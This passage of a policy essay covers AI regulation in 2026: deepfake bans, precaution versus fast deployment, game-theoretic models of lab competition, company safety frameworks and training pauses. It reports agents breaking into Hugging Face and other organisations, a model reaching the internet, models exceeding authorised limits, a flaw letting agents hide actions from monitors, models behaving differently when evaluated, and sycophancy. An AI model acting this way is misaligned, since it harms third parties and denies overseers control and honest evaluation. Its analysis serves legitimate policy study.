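Minnesota has also passed a ban, and by late July 2026 xAI had sued to block it on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, condemns both nudification apps and Grok, but considers the law badly drafted, far too broad and unconstitutional. He wants society to shun people who use such tools, though he grants that norms take time to form. Shunning is a weak remedy against a company like xAI, which responded to an outcry by putting the feature behind a paywall. But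 a narrower law could meet his objection to the drafting.

The EU's ban on intimate material has no exception for satire. It covers a lifelike nude of a prime minister even if she is shown standing on the moon, because only her body has to look realistic. A satirist can still draw a grotesque cartoon of her naked, or make a realistic video of her fully clothed and disclose that it is artificial. The ban restricts satire slightly, but it also prevents a man who circulates a fake nude of his former partner from excusing it as a joke.

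Political deepfakes without nudity are harder to forbid. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues doubt that product liability could cover them, because American law strongly protects political speech. They hope, however, that safeguards against sexual deepfakes would also discourage some political ones. A ban would require officials to decide whether a video mocking the government was satire or deception, and those officials would have an interest in the answer. The EU mostly deals with political deepfakes through its labelling rules.

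Over-blocking is a more practical problem, because a provider may face a large fine if its filters are too weak, but the ban imposes no penalty for refusing lawful requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 seek forbidden images. A filter that catches 99% of those still lets 100 through. If it also wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it blocks about 100,000 lawful requests a day, including some from swimwear retailers, life-drawing teachers and midwives making breastfeeding leaflets.

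Seck and Maier urged legislators to be realistic about this trade-off. The recitals help a little by listing lawful uses, such as virtual changing rooms, medical simulations and non-realistic artistic nudes. Wrongly refusing a lawful request is also less serious than wrongly allowing a harmful one. A retailer whose request is refused can reword it or hire a photographer, but a woman cannot take back a fake nude of herself once it is circulating. This difference justifies strict filters on uploaded photographs of real people, but it is a poor reason to refuse to generate a painting of an imaginary nude.

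## The arguments for precaution and for fast deployment

The EU banned nudification tools after people had downloaded them hundreds of millions of times, by which point the harm was clear. Frontier models are harder to legislate for because the worst feared harms, such as a terrorist starting an epidemic with a model's help, have not happened. Legislators have to decide how much evidence they need before restricting a model, and developers have to decide how long to test one before releasing it.

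### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a possible serious harm before it is proven. In its weak version, a lack of proof does not excuse inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the best-known example, the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A legislature that followed the weak version could require developers to test whether a model helps novices build weapons, even though nobody has shown that a model has done so.

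The strong version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so whoever creates a risk must first show that the activity is safe. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and prominent critic of the principle, writes in *Paralyzing Principle*, an article for the Cato Institute, that this version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. Under this rule, a developer could not release a model until it had shown that the model would not help anyone make a weapon. NASA's engineers originally had a similar burden before each shuttle launch.

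No developer could fully prove that its model is safe, because no set of tests covers every way users can word a request. The effect of requiring proof would therefore depend largely on how much evidence the regulator accepted as enough.

### Sunstein's objection and the replies

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) called the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing". Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently could not choose any of them. For example, if a regulator holds back a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software, criminals may find the flaws first. The regulator cannot prove that they won't, so the principle rules out holding the model back as well as releasing it.

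Noah Sachs defended the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He argued that shifting the burden of proof makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. A rule that puts this burden only on firms would not stop a regulator from taking precautions.

The risks of acting and of waiting may also be very unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* compares offshore oil drilling with saving energy, which carries no appreciable risk. Some choices about AI are just as unequal. For example, releasing a more lifelike chatbot voice a month late would do little harm.

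Sunstein still supported the precautionary principle, but only for the worst harms. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that regulators who face an irreversible harm, and know little about its size or likelihood, should buy an "option" by accepting a cost now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

A made-up example shows how such an option can be worth its price. A model would bring $100 million in benefits, but there is a 2% chance that it has a fault that would do $10 billion of damage. Releasing it at once would lose $100 million on average ($100 million in benefits minus $200 million in expected damage). Six months of testing would cost $10 million, and the developer would abandon the model if the tests found the fault. Testing first would gain $88 million on average (98% of $100 million, minus $10 million).

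| Chance of a fault | Damage if the developer releases it | Tests find the fault | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 billion, irreparable | Always | −$100 million | $88 million |
| 2% | $50 million, soon repaired | Always | $99 million | $88 million |
| 2% | $10 billion, irreparable | Half the time | −$100 million | −$11 million |
| 0.1% | $10 billion, irreparable | Always | $90 million | $89.9 million |

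Waiting is worthwhile if the damage would be huge and the tests are good, but not if the developer could soon repair the damage. If the tests miss half the faults, the developer should not release the model at all. The last row is the hardest to judge because nobody knows whether the real chance is closer to 2% or 0.1%.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so estimates of the risk are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Cass Sunstein draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argues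 that not knowing the odds is one reason to guard against the worst case. Another is that politicians tend to delay when a precaution costs money now and its benefits come much later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for better evidence has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it but do not know what needs changing. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. When people understood what cars did to cities, for example, they had already built suburbs where people needed a car.

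Advocates of caution argue that if society will be unable to remove a technology once it depends on it, it should set limits before then. Advocates of fast deployment stress that any early rule rests on guesses. A law written in 2019 to deal with GPT-2, for example, would have focused on fluent fake news and done little to address AI agents that break into computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that early rules can write the wrong categories into law. If a legislature classifies all insurance work as high-risk, it treats a system that rejects claims the same as one that only reads scanned forms. But legislators can correct some of their mistakes, as the EU did when it amended the AI Act in 2026.

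In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, addresses both the risk of acting too early and the risk of acting too late. He thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can lie, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now use extra time well, and he believes there is still time to act before models become critically dangerous.

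Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse. By that advice, a developer with doubts about a model should offer it through a hosted service, which the developer can change or switch off, before considering publishing the weights.

### The case for fast deployment

OpenAI calls its release strategy "iterative deployment". In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive Sam Altman argued that the company should release a series of increasingly capable systems so that people and institutions would have time to adapt and OpenAI could learn from how they used each one. Other arguments for fast deployment are that delay deprives people of benefits and that rivals will not wait.

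These arguments are much stronger for some faults than for others. If a hosted chatbot gives some users the wrong tax filing deadline, the developer can correct it in an afternoon, and most of those users can resolve the problem with a letter and perhaps a small fine. If an open-weight model can guide a novice through growing a deadly virus, the developer cannot recall the copies, and nobody can reverse an epidemic that results.

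Use reveals faults that tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved wildly in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not foreseen, and that Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Scale alone makes a big difference. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a team that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times a day. Users will soon complain about a fault such as a wrong tax date, but a person who wants to grow a virus will not report that the model was helpful, and the first clear sign of that fault may be an epidemic.

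Companies can also ignore what their testers notice. Some OpenAI testers felt that something was slightly off about an update to the GPT-4o model, but other results looked good and the company released it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, in April 2025, because the model flattered users excessively.

**Gradual release lets society adapt.** Teachers changed their assignments after ChatGPT appeared, and taxpayers can learn to check a chatbot's dates. Preparing for the virus is harder because firms that sell DNA would have to screen their orders before the model came out. A terrorist needs only one copy and will not wait for society to adapt. Smaller releases help only if people can tell from each one what is coming next and have enough time to act. Amodei fears that this time is shrinking, because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors.

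Delaying the deployment of AI also delays its benefits, and some people will die before those benefits reach them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths. But the harm also depends on how quickly people adopt new models, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric power because their owners first had to redesign them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since then, but if hospitals need years to adopt a model, delaying its release by six weeks probably does patients little harm. Supporters of fast deployment cannot easily claim both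 that society will have plenty of time to adapt and that every month of delay is a disaster.

Catching a wrong tax date doesn't justify a month's delay, but catching the virus fault may, since an epidemic would also kill people whom the new cures could have saved.

A company that slows down alone will fall behind because its rivals will not wait, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This doesn't justify leaving the tax date wrong, since customers may well prefer the chatbot that gets it right. In the virus example, a developer that holds its model back may gain only the three months until a competitor publishes a similar one, but health authorities could use that time. If every company would wait if the others did, the argument supports a rule binding all of them more than it supports haste.

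Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have to race. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that was careless. The comparison is about accidents, though, so it is less reassuring about a model that a terrorist abroad can download.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor share some of these premises but do not want governments to leave companies alone. They see AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that will transform society slowly and that people can keep under control. They think the risk of catastrophe from an AI system pursuing its own ends is speculative, meaning that it may be zero. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

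Narayanan and Kapoor would instead build resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm. When asked for a persuasive email, a model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so a strict filter blocks honest customers and a lax one helps criminals. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraud by both humans and AI. Other resilience measures include incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and research on how criminals actually use AI. Nearly all of these would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about AI.

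They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that if a few companies supplied everyone, a single flaw could affect thousands of services at once. They admit that their preference for open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared.

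Resilience deals well with the wrong tax date and fairly well with fraud, but it does less for a woman whose classmates are already sharing a fake nude of her. Narayanan and Kapoor would counter the virus by restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which would stop terrorists whether or not they used AI. But they also mention the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. If these defences do not yet exist, holding back the most dangerous models is one way to gain time to build them.

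The Hugging Face incident also raises doubts about one of their assumptions. They argued that a system prone to bad behaviour would fail in less critical settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, which fits this argument, but they broke into another company's systems while doing so. Experience with weaker systems therefore protects people only if the tests are safe.

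### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

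The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). This is close to Sunstein's idea of an option, and it is a modest one because developing the tools does not commit anyone to using them.

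Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors and so speed up progress until people can no longer follow or control it. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, equally ready to attack targets nobody had given it, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he reached these figures.

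His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent this.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

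Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on making models behave as intended would greatly reduce the danger. As the third row of the table suggests, this depends on whether researchers would find most of the faults in that time. He gives examples of what they could study but no proof that they would succeed.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law for frontier companies. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. Regulators could also block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities, though he suggested no thresholds. Anthropic adopted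 a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than slow down a little. He supposes that a self-improving AI might need six more generations to become overwhelmingly powerful, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports much of the plan, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build such systems safely.

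### The replies of Trump and Zuckerberg

President Trump rejected the September essay within a day. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising things that would not happen. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* He gave no reason for ruling it out. His point about winning repeats the argument from rivals, which Amodei partly accepts, since he wants to keep advanced chips from China while American companies slow down. But later that month the White House announced an accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei's sequel, advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

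Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued that each company has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. He said users will not want agents that disobey them, and a company is liable if its systems cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same. He also said Meta would use most of its computing power to serve people rather than to race towards recursive self-improvement.

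Meta's delay is a counterexample to the claim that no company can wait alone. But the incentives Zuckerberg describes work best for faults that annoy the customer, like the wrong tax date. Grok's users were getting the pictures they asked for, and most of the women in those pictures hadn't chosen the product. Liability protects people like them better, but no company has enough money to compensate the victims of an epidemic.

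### Who would gain from regulation

Many people suspect that Amodei wants rules because they would help Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that many of the organisations that might audit AI companies have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw his call for rules as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

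Trump suspected the opposite, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can hardly both enrich Anthropic and ruin it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the sequel, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This suggests that investors did not expect ruin, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

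The details of the proposal only partly support the suspicion. Its duties would fall only on frontier companies, so start-ups would not need large legal teams. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the regulations. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. But limiting everyone's speed would make it harder for others to overtake the leaders, including Anthropic.

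Amodei may be right about the danger whatever his motives, but those motives are a good reason not to let him choose the remedy. Karpf argues that the industry should not police itself. A public body could set the pace and pick evaluators who have no ties to the companies they examine.

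## Whether frontier developers stay cautious under competition

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about how careful a company can be while its rivals hurry. A simple game with made-up numbers shows what each has to assume. Two developers each decide whether to be careful with their next model or to go fast. The table gives one developer's result for each combination of choices, and the same table applies to the other. The numbers include everything a developer cares about, such as revenue, reputation and the risk of a disaster.

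| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Developer goes fast | 4 | 2 |

If a developer expects its rival to be careful, going fast gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3, because it launches first and wins customers. If it expects its rival to go fast, going fast gives it 2 instead of 1. It therefore goes fast in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both get 2 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if both developers understand the danger, and promising each other to be careful doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

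Now suppose that anyone who goes fast is certain to incur a penalty of 2, such as a fine. Going fast then gives 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a fast one, while being careful still gives 3 and 1. Both developers are therefore careful, and neither incurs the penalty. Any certain penalty above 1 would work, but a penalty of 2 changes nothing if developers think they have less than an even chance of incurring it.

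### A smaller prize for going fast

Suppose instead that there is no penalty, but that going fast against a careful rival gives a developer 2.5 rather than 4, perhaps because customers distrust a hurried model. A developer that expects its rival to be careful now prefers to be careful too, because it gets 3 when both are careful. If it expects its rival to go fast, it still goes fast. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

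Caution can last in a stag hunt without any penalty if the developers trust each other enough. With these payoffs, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. (If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful gives 1 + 2p on average and going fast gives 2 + 0.5p, which are equal when p is 2/3.) An inspector who could show each developer what the other was doing might be enough to sustain caution. In the prisoner's dilemma, an inspector alone would not help, because a developer would go fast even if it knew its rival was careful.

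Trust is harder among many developers. Suppose a developer has eight rivals, each independently 90% likely to be careful, and a single hasty rival would spoil the benefit of waiting. The chance that all eight are careful is 43%, so the developer should go fast.

### What safety frameworks promise

In a safety framework, a developer promises to be careful in particular circumstances. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025.

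The typical developer first works out how a model could cause a catastrophe, most often by helping someone make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or speeding up AI research. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights, or stops if those safeguards are not ready.

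OpenAI's framework, for example, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

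All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve also reserved the right to update their frameworks, so they can change their own commitments. The company usually also decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

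Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a framework. OpenAI began rewriting its own in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and a new model, Astra, came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. By the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, the revision looks more like learning than normalization of deviance.

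### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made. Anthropic had promised to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, published in February 2026. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

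Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change to *TIME* by saying that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, so everyone had a reason to hope that the tests would find no such capabilities. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

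Kaplan's reason makes sense in either game, since a careful developer gets a payoff of only 1 against a fast rival. Karnofsky's is less obvious and in some ways more troubling. A strict rule may make a company less safe, because testers who know that one result would cost billions may start to interpret doubtful results generously. A softer rule could produce more honest testing. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let outsiders judge the results, which would have relieved its staff of much of the pressure.

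Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing firms that pay for training would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns, however sincere the company was at the start.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. This could easily happen in a stag hunt, because each developer that makes its caution conditional gives the others less reason to trust that it will stay cautious.

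### Three alleged breaches

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises. The group accuses three companies of breaking rules that were still in force.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classified it as "High" for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, this classification meant that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi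 Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on 12 February, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance, but a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

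xAI had promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it acts on a computer than when it chats.

OpenAI and xAI dispute what their rules meant rather than what they did, while the accusation against Google depends on an inference about which model was running. The case against xAI is the easiest to follow because xAI had published a number. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, so counting breaches may be unfair to companies that write precise rules. None of the three cases shows that a model did any harm, or that fear of rivals caused the breach rather than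 carelessness or an honest reading of the text. But each company judged its own compliance, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the model was released.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its fourth safety index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. Five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. An A+, the top grade, is worth 4.3 points.

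| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Safety frameworks | Plans for existential risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- |
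| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | F |

The institute's text lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C+, but its table lists a C. The table is probably right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 points that a C+ is worth.

Four companies' grades fell in about half a year and only Meta's rose. This fits the view that competition reduces caution, but the institute also added two indicators and a reviewer, which may explain some of the change. The differences between the companies are more informative. All nine compete in roughly the same market, yet Anthropic's score is eight times that of Mistral, which is from the EU, where the law is strictest. If competition alone determined how careful companies were, their scores should be much closer together.

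The grades have much the same weakness as SaferAI's, since companies control what they disclose and the institute cannot check their claims. The institute admits that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. The index also rewards some agreement with the institute. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

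The reviewers complained that companies pay too little attention to the risks of models they use internally. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The reviewers' concern proved relevant the following month with the Hugging Face incident, which began inside OpenAI's own testing.

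### The pauses and what came before them

According to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, many OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported on 18 August. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

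Anthropic's halt followed incidents of its own. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, in some cases as early as April. It said in a post on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI made its longest list of changes after a research model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Before resuming on 1 October, it cut training off from the live internet and had teams of agents try to break out. They exposed further flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

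Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group of AI safety evaluators, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

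OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of the caution that developers promise in their frameworks, because it followed test results. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage, and says that these slow its releases. But it made the Astra decision within weeks of a serious incident, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing, so it is hard to know how it would have responded to the same test results in a calmer year.

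On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay: the company would start training its next model in January instead of November, mainly to improve the model's behaviour and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic chose this delay voluntarily, nine months after withdrawing its pledge to pause, so a company may act more or less cautiously than its written promises suggest. Anthropic was also among the leaders at the time, and a leader can wait six weeks more safely than a company trying to catch up.

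Developers have shown they can stop, and more than once they did so without waiting for their rivals. But they mostly stopped after something had already gone wrong, which would be too late if the fault had led to an epidemic.

### Which game the evidence fits

Developers mostly talk as though they were in a stag hunt. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained of making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and asked for shared standards that would require developers to show they had enough safeguards before passing each new threshold. Jakub Pachocki had made a similar proposal on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

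By the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all supported the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that they wanted one only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that each could verify. None of them offered to stop first or specified what would start or end the pause.

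Statements like these can't settle the question, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too. It benefits when its rival is careful, so it would want to persuade the rival to slow down and then go fast itself. OpenAI gave no figure for what it lost by pausing, and it has a further reason to stress that loss, since it wants rules that would bind its competitors.

Actions that could put a developer at a disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, although this could help competitors. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI considers it the closest thing to a model's IQ. A company has little reason to reveal its progress unless it thinks rivals might respond by being more careful. This supports the stag hunt model only slightly, because the figures measure how capable OpenAI's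 models are, not how carefully the company handles them.

The unilateral pauses don't fit either game very well. If OpenAI had no idea what its rivals were doing, it should have gone fast in both, unless it was inclined to trust them. The simplest explanation is that the incidents made going fast less attractive. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm faces investigators, worried customers and the risk of another break-in soon, so going fast may briefly be worse than being careful, whatever its rivals do. Another explanation is that people at OpenAI were frightened by what they saw and cared more about that than about market share. The second kind of caution would probably last longer, but outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

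Developers may also have different payoffs. Suppose a leading company would get 2.5 by going fast against a careful rival, while a challenger would get 4 because it has more to gain. The challenger goes fast whatever the leader does. The leader knows this, so it goes fast too, although it would have been content to wait. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could inspect one another, they might all stay careful until a company outside the group came close enough to threaten them. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described in October how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on a way of pacing AI.

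Inspectors might therefore be enough for companies that already want to be careful, but a company with a bigger prize would need a penalty. Even an honest inspector could pass a dangerous model, because recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

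1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The Accord mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
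4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of both.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", but no federal agency supervises it and the government does not certify anyone's compliance. Other laws could still apply. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an FTC investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. A broken public promise might be useful evidence in such a case.

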